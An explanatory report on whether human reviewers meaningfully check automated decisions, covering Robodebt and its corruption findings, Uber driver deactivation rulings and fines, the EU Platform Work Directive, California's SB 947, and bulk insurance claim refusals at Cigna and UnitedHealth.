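A sealed chapter of the Royal Commission's July 2023 report recommended further investigation of particular people. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), a new federal body. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* identifies them as Morrison and five officials.

The NACC at first declined to investigate. Its commissioner had declared a conflict of interest, and the NACC's inspector ordered a review of whether he had handled it properly. A deputy led the investigation that began in April 2025, and the commissioner took no part.

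The investigators heard from more than 40 witnesses and published their findings on 11 March 2026. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* states that Withnell and Wilson engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four people did not. It found that Withnell intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet submission in 2015, and that Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

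The NACC did not refer either of them to prosecutors. It judged that there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because criminal courts cannot use key admissions made during its investigation. The NACC was good at getting explanations, but the way it got them made punishment less likely. Victims now have a 445-page account of what happened but will probably not get a trial, so how well this outcome serves them depends on which they wanted more.

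The Royal Commission had criticised Morrison for misleading Cabinet, but the NACC concluded that he had relied on departmental advice. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed this as clearing him. The Greens, however, complained that the scheme's political and bureaucratic "architects" had escaped, according to The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026). The Greens have a point, but their criticism applies more to the law than to the investigators. The NACC had to decide whether people had acted corruptly, and someone can approve a terrible scheme without being corrupt. Both adverse findings are about deceiving other officials, so neither establishes who should answer for the decision to use averaging.

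A separate public service inquiry could consider poor conduct that fell short of corruption. In September 2024 it found that Leon had breached the Public Service Act 13 times, including by misrepresenting legal advice and by delaying advice to the minister about averaging. By then she had left the service and was running a university. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had already recommended changing the law to make clear that the public service commissioner can investigate former agency heads and make disciplinary declarations against them. A declaration would at least be public, but it's a mild consequence for someone who has already left the service.

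The government has since released the sealed chapter. All the investigations it recommended are now complete, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

### The official, the rule and the people who approved it

There are two reasons to think the department should have kept its officials. An officer who called the warehouse or looked at the man's payslips would have seen at once that he had earned nothing while on benefit. Officers also work slowly, so a bad rule would have affected far fewer people.

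The unlawful debts date from July 2015, a year before the online system replaced the manual one. Morrison maintains that income averaging was a longstanding practice. If so, officials had sometimes done by hand what the software later did in bulk. An officer who sees only the annual figure and has instructions to divide it by 26 will get the same A$500 a fortnight and sign for the same false debt, and her signature would not make that debt lawful.

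The debts were therefore false more because the rule was unlawful than because no official made the decision, though removing officials explains why there were so many. Neither explains why the scheme lasted so long after lawyers objected to it. The people who withheld or ignored the legal advice deserve most of the blame for that. There was no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, because the program did not learn and anyone in the department could have found its mistake with a calculator.

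Unlike Robodebt, the system behind the Dutch childcare benefits scandal kept caseworkers in the process. The tax authority, which pays childcare benefit, used a program to score applications for risk and sent the riskiest to staff for checking. Staff often did not know why the program had picked a family. If they found a small fault, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back. It interpreted the law as all or nothing, and for years the courts agreed. Many families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and the authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters.

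The Dutch caseworkers could read a file and contact a parent, which the Australian software could not. But this helped little when the rule prevented a proportionate response and the score had already marked the family as suspect. The political consequences were greater than in Australia, at least at first. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 and the government resigned a month later, but the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election in March.

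### Australian law since Robodebt

The Royal Commission asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automation in public services. People would have a clear way to get a decision reviewed, departments would explain on their websites how they used automation, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The Commission also wanted a public body with the power to audit automated systems.

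The government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, but as of late 2026, Australia still has no general law on automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, as its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) records. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

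Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September rather than wait any longer. It would require agencies to assess the risks of automation and explain automated decisions to the people affected, according to OPAX's summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). It would also generally stop them from automating decisions that call for discretion. The government is unlikely to support the bill because ministers are still working on their own safeguards, according to the news report *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (Kate Chaney MP, 2026).

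Some narrower changes have gone ahead. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), which guides officials who commission new laws, states that a system needs express legal authority to make administrative decisions under legislation. This addresses the right problem, since looking for that authority in 2015 should have exposed the legal obstacle. But Robodebt's officials already had advice about the law, and guidance will not help much if the next officials leave such advice out of the Cabinet papers. A bill described in iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill* went further by imposing a duty on public servants to assist the Ombudsman's investigations.

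Parliament can also make automation easier by expressly authorising it. A 2026 disability insurance bill would let software make decisions that involve discretion or an "evaluative judgement", according to Feedbagel's *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary government decisions*. Averaging was unlawful because parliament had never allowed it, and a parliament that wants the savings can pass a law allowing it.

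Software can also fall out of date when the law changes. In November 2024, officials told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that another department might have been unlawfully cancelling job seekers' payments. The Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't", investigates those cancellations.

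## Drivers dismissed by software, and laws that require a human to dismiss

Robodebt's online version often had no human reviewer, but Uber told a Dutch court that two employees had to agree before it closed a driver's account for fraud. The court accepted this in 2021, but in 2023 an appeal court found the employees' involvement little more than symbolic. The EU and California have since adopted laws that require a human to take part in dismissals. The EU law covers Uber's drivers, though California's probably does not.

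### The first Amsterdam rulings

When Uber "deactivates" drivers, it shuts them out of the app through which they get their work. Uber sent several drivers, most of them in Britain, messages that accused them of fraud and ended their access. They sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data, supported them. Other drivers sued Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that operated in Britain at the time.

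On 11 March 2021 the district court ruled on Uber's deactivation of four drivers. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, Uber argued that when its software found signs of fraud, a specialised team investigated, following internal protocols and drawing on its own knowledge and experience. It said it deactivated a driver only if two members of the team agreed. The court considered this meaningful human involvement, so the drivers could not rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts only decisions that software makes alone.

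The court had not tested Uber's description because the drivers had not disputed it. EU Law Analysis (2021) points out that Dutch civil courts generally treat one side's statement as established if the other side does not contest it.

The court ruled against Ola on the same question, holding that its use of an algorithm to deduct money from one driver's earnings was an automated decision, according to Fountain Court Chambers, whose barrister Jacob Turner worked for the drivers. Their lawyer, Anton Ekker, told UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that he knew of no earlier case in which a court had found workers subject to automated decisions under Article 22.

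The Amsterdam court also ordered Uber to reinstate several other drivers because an algorithm had dismissed them, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes. But Uber had not appeared in that case, so the court ruled by default. The 2021 decisions therefore provide very little evidence about Uber's reviewers, because Uber gave no account of them in this case and nobody disputed its account in the other.

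### What the appeal court wanted to know

On appeal, the four drivers did dispute that anyone had properly reviewed their cases, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal agreed. The court wanted evidence that the review had been meaningful, including evidence of who the reviewers were, what they knew about the work and what information they had used.

Uber's staff had made the decisions remotely, from an office in Kraków, Poland, without giving the drivers a chance to be heard. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, notes that there was no personal contact. Uber also never made clear the reviewers' qualifications or knowledge, according to TaxiPoint, a trade publication. The court concluded that their involvement was not much more than "a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Fountain Court Chambers, 2023).

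A conversation matters because the driver may be able to explain the data. Suppose his phone loses its signal in a long tunnel, and his recorded position jumps by a mile when it reconnects. An app that fakes a phone's location can leave a similar trace, so the software flags him for fraud. Two careful employees in Kraków, looking at the same trace, may well agree that he cheated. If they rang him, he could tell them about the tunnel, and they could check whether his position jumped there on other days.

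The ruling concerned only a handful of drivers. The court found that Uber, the only party that knew what its review team in Kraków did, had not proved that the team did enough. It did not find that the team confirmed every flag. It seems fair to require this proof from a company that relies on its own reviewers as a defence, since dismissed drivers can't observe the reviewers' work. The two courts judged the same process and reached opposite results, largely because the drivers disputed Uber's account the second time.

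On the same day, the appeal court issued two linked judgments about access to data at Uber and Ola, which covered more than dismissals. According to TechCrunch extracts on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the court also counted assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and calculating "fraud probability scores" as automated decisions. In 2021 the district court had thought that Uber's automated matching of drivers with passengers did not affect drivers enough to count. The companies now had to explain the logic behind these decisions. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, adds that trade secrets did not justify withholding information that drivers needed to understand the decisions.

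### Uber's reviewers and the five conditions

On paper the reviewers had plenty of authority. If both had to agree, either of them could save a driver's account.

Their information was worse, because they heard only Uber's side. Nobody outside the company could tell whether they understood why the software had picked a particular driver. Uber does not appear to have shown how long they spent on a case, or how often they cleared someone whom the software had flagged. The second figure could have been Uber's best defence, since a court could hardly have called the team's work symbolic if it had cleared one flagged driver in three. If the team had cleared almost nobody, Uber would have had to reinvestigate a sample of cases to show that the software was that accurate.

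Reviewers probably had more reason to confirm a flag than to overturn it. If they cleared a fraudster by mistake, Uber could lose money and a manager might notice. Drivers complained that they had no way to appeal, so a reviewer was unlikely to hear again about a flag wrongly confirmed. Uber faced no penalty for such mistakes until drivers took it to court.

### Why the drivers needed their data

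A driver who receives a message about "fraud" may not know which trips it concerns, so he can't say what happened on them. He also can't dispute Uber's claims about its reviewers unless he knows something about those reviewers. The company that dismissed him has almost all the relevant evidence.

The GDPR offers a way round this by letting people ask an organisation for the data it holds on them. In 2021 the district court ordered Uber to disclose data about the drivers' alleged fraud and their individual ratings. Ola had to disclose its fraud probability scores, its "earning profiles" and the data it had used in a surveillance system. But the right to learn the logic of a decision mostly depends on showing that the decision was automated, and a driver may need to know the logic to show that. The drivers overcame this problem only because the appeal court expected Uber to prove that humans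 had been involved.

The appeal court ordered Uber to disclose the factors behind the dismissals and the weight given to each. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers and owed €584,000 in penalties, according to ADCU, which had supported the claims.

Uber and Ola had also argued in 2021 that the drivers were abusing the right of access because they wanted the data for their union and their lawsuits. The district court rejected this. The European Commission's proposed limits on such requests, which the European Trade Union Institute's study criticised, would make the argument easier to make. Under those limits, a company could have refused the drivers' requests on the ground that their main purpose, challenging their dismissals, had nothing to do with data protection.

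Employers have a real complaint, because some former employees demand every email that mentions them, mainly to get a better settlement. But challenging a dismissal isn't abuse, and the law should make that clear. Even under the milder draft that EU governments produced in June 2026, a company with good lawyers could spend months trying to show that a driver's request was abusive.

### The fine of 2026

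Regulators took even longer than the courts. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority led the case because Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands. It fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU. In August 2026 it fined Uber another €824,990,000 for automated decisions, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Sterling ranks this as the second-largest fine under the GDPR, after Meta's €1.2 billion (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

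The fine concerns events between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority found that, without human involvement, Uber's software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. Uber considers the fine disproportionate and plans to appeal. It says the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation, according to Reuters extracts on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website.

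If Uber is right about the permanent removals, the case against it is much weaker. Its argument about brief suspensions is less convincing but has some legal force, because Article 22 covers only decisions with significant effects, and an hour without rides may not be significant. A few days without income is more likely to be significant for a driver who has to pay for a car every week.

Uber was fined for leaving humans out of the decision. A company that reacted to the fine by hiring people to click "deactivate" could still lose in court, because the 2023 judgment concerned humans who contributed too little to the decision.

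### The EU Platform Work Directive

In October 2024 the EU adopted the Platform Work Directive, which covers companies that organise people's work through an app or website. CMS's *From gig to guarantee* gives food delivery and taxi services as examples. Much of the argument about the directive has been over which of these workers count as employees, but its rules on automated management also protect the self-employed.

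Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account or contract, or any equally harmful decision. This rule is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR because it has no exceptions for contracts, consent or national laws. It also covers temporary suspensions, so a platform could not defend an automatic suspension by saying it was brief. Software may still assign rides and set prices, but workers can ask for an explanation of those decisions.

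At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their automated systems' decisions affect workers, and involve the workers' representatives in the evaluation. They must also employ enough people to oversee those systems effectively. These overseers must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing it. Article 14 of the AI Act does not give overseers this protection.

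The platform must also give workers who lose their accounts written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and a contact person who can discuss the facts with them. If they ask for a review, the platform must answer with precise reasons within two weeks. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is not possible, pay compensation. The driver in the tunnel could use these rights to tell someone about the tunnel, but might be without work for two weeks first.

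A weakness in the drafting is that the people who oversee and evaluate the systems must be competent and protected from reprisals, while whoever closes an account need only be "a human being". Uber could argue that its two employees in Kraków met that description. Judges may well interpret the rule in line with the GDPR cases, but it would be simpler if national laws applied the same standards to whoever closes the account.

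Requiring a human for every suspension could also cause harm. If a passenger reports that a driver is drunk, the platform should probably suspend him at once and investigate afterwards. A large platform can keep staff on duty all night for such reports, but a small one may struggle to afford this, and any platform could receive more reports than its staff can handle. A short automatic suspension, followed promptly by a human decision, would be a sensible compromise, but the directive does not provide for one.

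Member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass national laws putting the Platform Work Directive into effect. In August, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) described progress across the EU as slow. The Czech government had published a draft law but expected its main provisions to start in January 2027. Germany was still drafting its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). CMS reported that Hungary had not taken any steps.

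These delays matter because a driver generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until a national law implements it. Drivers in Britain, who brought most of the Amsterdam claims, will not benefit because Britain has left the EU.

### California's No Robo Bosses bills

In 2025 California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 7), a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October. His message appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026). Newsom accepted that automated systems can harm workers, but he thought the bill would burden businesses with notices about "even the most innocuous tools". He also objected to a clause that would have stopped employers from using customer ratings as a system's main source of data. He argued that ratings can help reward good employees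 and that the legislature should deal with specific misuses of them.

The legislature did not override the veto, and McNerney returned with a narrower bill, SB 947. It dropped the clause on ratings and the requirement that employers announce their systems in advance. The June 2026 version still protected independent contractors, covered deactivations and required a human reviewer to investigate independently. It also banned employers from making decisions based on predictions of a worker's behaviour. Uber, Lyft and many other companies and trade associations opposed it.

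Legislators weakened the bill again before passing it. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that "employee" replaced "worker" and that "deactivation" was removed from the list of decisions covered. The old wording remains in one clause on enforcement, apparently by oversight. Since a 2020 ballot measure, California has treated most app-based drivers as independent contractors, so the law probably does not protect them, even though their dismissals had done the most to draw attention to the problem.

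Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, along with several related laws. One requires employers to notify workers if AI is responsible for mass layoffs, and another bans using biometric data to predict workers' emotions (ABC News, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions got seven of the nine AI bills they wanted. Newsom vetoed the other two, which concerned health workers.

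From 1 July 2027, *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) forbids an employer to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies *primarily* on such a system must have a human corroborate the result. If the human cannot do so, or concludes the result is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

| | EU Platform Work Directive | California's SB 947 |
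|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | People who work through platforms, including the self-employed | Employees in most industries, unless a union agreement waives the law |
| What the human must do | Decide whether to restrict, suspend or close the account | Corroborate the system's result if the employer mainly relied on it |
| What the worker gets | Written reasons, a contact person, and an answer within two weeks to a request for review | A notice that a human corroborated the result, a contact person, and a description of the data if the worker asks |
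| Protection for reviewers who disagree with the system | Yes, for staff who oversee it | Nothing specific |
| When it starts | When national laws take effect | 1 July 2027 |

The law requires less than the word "corroborate" suggests. The reviewer may use other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses, but may also use the same data that went into the system. Suppose a warehouse's software flags an employee for long idle periods because her scanner kept losing its connection. A manager opens the scanner's log, finds the same idle periods and confirms the result. The manager has probably complied with the law without speaking to her. The June version's requirement of an independent investigation would have been harder to satisfy this way.

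In *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), CDF Labor Law tells employers that a manager will need to go through evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and interviews. Such a serious review would exceed the legal requirement, because the law lists these only as examples of what a reviewer may use.

The law is stronger on the burden of proof. Once the authorities have shown that an automated system played a part in a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This would have helped the Amsterdam drivers a great deal in 2021. An earlier draft also let workers sue for damages, but the final law leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which may be less than a thorough investigation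 costs, though a court can also award damages.

### Employers' objections

The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argued that SB 947 would regulate low-risk software in businesses of every size, raise costs and expose small employers to lawsuits over minor mistakes. McNerney replied that the bill doesn't ban any workplace from using automated systems, and only ensures that a human takes part in critical decisions. The later amendments make his reply more convincing, because the duty to involve a human now applies only to discipline and dismissal. Most employers presumably already look at the evidence before they dismiss someone, so they will have little to add except a notice.

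The business groups also feared that the law would discourage the development of tools that could reduce bias, a concern that supporters did not answer adequately. A manager who can reject the software's result may excuse employees he likes but not others, so human review can reintroduce bias that a well-designed system had avoided. An employer could detect this by comparing the employees whose flags its managers dismiss with those whose flags they confirm. SB 947 does not require this comparison, but the European directive's regular evaluations might reveal the pattern.

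Supporters relied on a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60 per cent of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those let it make final decisions without human input. A single commercial survey is weak evidence of how common this is. The legislative analysis has a better example, of a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans to judge how safely people drove. The system penalised drivers when other cars cut in front of them, and some lost a bonus as a result. A manager who watched the footage would have seen the other car, but one who checked only the number of penalties would have confirmed them. SB 947 may not require either check, because losing a bonus does not necessarily count as discipline.

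## Health insurance claims refused in bulk under a doctor's signature

Under SB 947, any manager can corroborate the software's result. California's rule for health insurers is stricter. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary. In 2023, journalists reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, were signing such refusals in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

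### Why an insurer needs a doctor

An American insurer can refuse a claim on grounds that require no medical knowledge, such as a lapsed policy or a missing billing code. Refusing it because the treatment was not "medically necessary" means contradicting the doctor who ordered it. Many states therefore require one of the insurer's doctors, usually called a medical director, to review the claim first, and insurers often promise this in their policies. Regulators expect the medical director to examine the patient's records, check the insurer's coverage policy and use professional judgement.

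### How PxDx worked

In March 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. The article drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees. It described a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which worked as follows:

1. Cigna listed certain tests and procedures, along with the diagnoses for which it would pay for each.
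2. After a patient's treatment, software compared the codes on the bill with the list.
3. If the codes did not match, the software sent the claim to a medical director for refusal.
4. The medical director signed refusals in batches, without opening the patients' files.
5. The patient received a letter with the medical director's signature, which said the treatment was not medically necessary.

"We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters, adding that 50 claims took about ten seconds.

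Cigna wanted the system because individual review was expensive, according to Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built it. A nurse and a doctor normally screened a claim before the insurer refused it, which could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had simply paid for many cheap tests. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, and it did so after officials estimated that Cigna would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. Reviewing each of those claims individually would have cost more than paying it.

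Nicholas van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test in 2021 because his doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. He appealed, and another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though one would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary and Cigna paid.

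### Cigna's reply

Cigna disputes much of this account. The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* describes PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for about 50 common, low-cost services. Cigna says it pays 94 per cent of these claims automatically, and that the refusals make up less than 1 per cent of all its claims. It also says the process denies nobody care, because the review happens after treatment. A doctor who used the wrong code can resubmit the claim, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill patients for refused claims. According to Cigna, more than 200 diagnoses justify a vitamin D test, and the test does not improve treatment for patients who have none of them.

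The company also rejects the description of its doctors. Its lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over PxDx, but did not give a different figure. They said medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal.

Some of this defence is sound. If the 94 per cent figure held during the two months ProPublica examined, PxDx handled about 5 million claims and paid 4.7 million of them without delay. A published list of codes is also more predictable than the opinion of whichever doctor opens the file. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* argues that van Terheyden's claim was a poor example, although its author has little doubt that Cigna and every other insurer refuse claims they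 should pay.

Cigna's other arguments are weaker. It says that PxDx does not involve algorithms, and repeated this in court (Cigna, 2025), but matching codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word. Cigna also says that its clients, such as employers, get the savings. That makes sense for employers who pay their staff's medical bills and hire Cigna to run the plan, but less sense where Cigna itself pays the bills.

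A doctor is needed when a patient's good reason for a test isn't on the policy's list, and finding that reason usually means opening the file. Cigna could argue that its experts made the real decision when they wrote the coverage policy, and that a doctor need only confirm that the policy applies. But software can confirm that two codes don't match.

### A hundred hours of review

According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022. The table shows how much work 300,000 reviews would take at different speeds, assuming a full-time doctor works about 330 hours in two months.

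| Time per claim | Total time | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds (the former doctor's "50 at a time") | 17 hours | Less than a tenth of one |
| 1.2 seconds (the reported average) | 100 hours | About a third of one |
| 30 seconds | 2,500 hours | 8 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 hours | 75 |

The last row amounts to about 12 working years. No law requires five minutes per claim, and a simple claim may need less, but even 30 seconds per claim is 25 times the reported average. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in the two months, which would have taken about five working years at five minutes each.

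Cigna's doctors had the authority to approve any of these claims. The most obvious thing they lacked was time, since a person can read only about five words in 1.2 seconds. A doctor could read a policy once and apply it to 50 similar claims, but would still have to look at each claim to notice anything unusual.

The doctors also had poor information. In its account of what they reviewed, Cigna does not mention the patient's medical records, and former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked even basic details such as race and gender.

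How often the doctors overruled the software is less certain. An internal spreadsheet listed how many PxDx cases each doctor had handled, and former doctors said all of these cases were refusals. If so, the doctors agreed with the software every time. Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they cleared their PxDx cases. If agreeing with the software is the fastest option, an incentive to work fast has much the same effect as an incentive to refuse claims, although the company says the directors had no incentive to refuse. A doctor was unlikely to hear about a mistake, because Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. Under the European test of meaningful involvement, these signatures would probably count as a token gesture.

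### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

Critics of UnitedHealth instead say that the company pressed staff who dealt with patients to follow a computer's forecast. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of Medicare, which is the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages patients' care after they leave hospital, including rehabilitation in nursing facilities. naviHealth's nH Predict tool compares each patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient will need.

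Wendell Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, allegedly because of the algorithm. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. Potter, a former Cigna spokesman who now criticises the industry, adds that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

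For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is about five hours. If the target applied to every patient, staff had almost no discretion. If it applied to an average, a coordinator could give one patient an extra week, but would have to take a week from others. Coordinators might know a patient well, have time to think and still follow the forecast, because they could lose their jobs for disagreeing with it. Consequences for reviewers are supposed to stop them from approving decisions carelessly, but these would have discouraged coordinators from disagreeing even after a careful review.

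UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to decide coverage. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that the company's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This finding does not show whether the tool caused the increase or how many of the extra refusals were wrong.

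### What the courts have decided

Neither case has reached trial, so nobody has yet proved that Cigna or UnitedHealth let software decide. The most important ruling against Cigna is the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (March 2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

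The judge ruled for Cigna on much of the case. After considering evidence, the judge found that three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, had not gone through PxDx. The judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for the refused benefits because they had not shown that their plans covered the treatments.

The legal claims that survived concern the alleged lack of review. Cigna's policies said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise by having doctors sign the refusals. The judge held that the promise could not be read to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request, as the plaintiffs allege, cannot even oversee the algorithm. He left open whether Cigna's doctors had reviewed requests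 in name only. Under his reading of the policies, a patient could have a valid complaint about the review even if a careful doctor would also have refused the claim.

Two named plaintiffs remain after a third left the case under the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and faces a similar class action in Connecticut. The two sides proposed that the plaintiffs ask by 29 October 2026 to represent everyone affected, and that written arguments on the request continue until March 2027. The court had earlier scheduled a trial for November 2027.

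The suit against UnitedHealth also depends on a promise in the company's contracts that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. Federal law overrode several of the plaintiffs' claims, but the judge let them argue that the company broke those contracts. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended how long care should last. The disclosures could show whether the 1 per cent target was as strict as critics say. The company does not have to disclose the tool's source code.

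The plaintiffs want compensation partly for what they paid for their plans, arguing in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that they paid for a review process that nH Predict replaced. UnitedHealth wanted to reply with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops people from suing over prices filed with a regulator. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September let UnitedHealth raise this defence, and UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026) denies any liability. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, set a deadline of 31 December for the request to represent all affected patients and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. The September hearing may have pushed these dates back.

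Promises in an insurance policy protect patients less reliably than a statute does, because an insurer that loses a case over those promises can reword its next policy but not the statute.

### What successful appeals show

When few patients appeal, the results are weak evidence of how often an insurer's refusals are wrong, though critics often cite them as proof that most are. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that patients who appealed won about 90 per cent of the time, which is the source of the widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. It also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 1,000 refusals, that would mean two appeals, fewer than two reversals on average, and 998 refusals that no one appealed.

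Potter's figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023 are more informative. The insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of these refusals, and more than 80 per cent of the appeals succeeded. That means roughly 380,000 appeals and 310,000 reversals, so insurers reversed about one refusal in ten. If the refusals that nobody appealed were wrong just as often, insurers should have reversed more than 2 million of those too.

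The success rate of appeals is an imperfect guide to how many refusals were wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the rate is higher than it would be if everyone did. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first reviewer was careless, because the patient's doctor may have sent records that were missing before. But many people with good cases never appeal. PBS News Hour reported federal data showing that customers appealed only about 0.2 per cent of more than 49 million refusals in 2021. Someone with a bill for a few hundred dollars may decide that seven months of letters is not worth it, and former Cigna employees said the company knew this. A failed appeal doesn't prove that the insurer was right either, since van Terheyden lost his first one.

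An insurer could settle much of this uncertainty by giving a random sample of unappealed refusals to independent doctors with the full files.

### New rules on medical reviewers

California's older rule required a doctor or another competent professional to make the decision, but the same sentence did not describe what reviewing a claim involves. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, partly fills this gap by requiring the reviewer to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A doctor who saw only two codes would have trouble meeting this requirement. Software may assist, but it may not itself refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and it may not rely only on data about groups of patients. But federal law generally prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, so many people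 who work for large companies fall outside SB 1120's protection.

Medicare has similar rules for private plans. Since 2024 insurers have had to base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances, including the medical history and the treating doctor's recommendations. A physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review a refusal before the insurer issues it. In February 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending someone's care, and that they must reassess the patient first. This guidance prohibits what critics accuse UnitedHealth of doing, but not staff targets based on the prediction.

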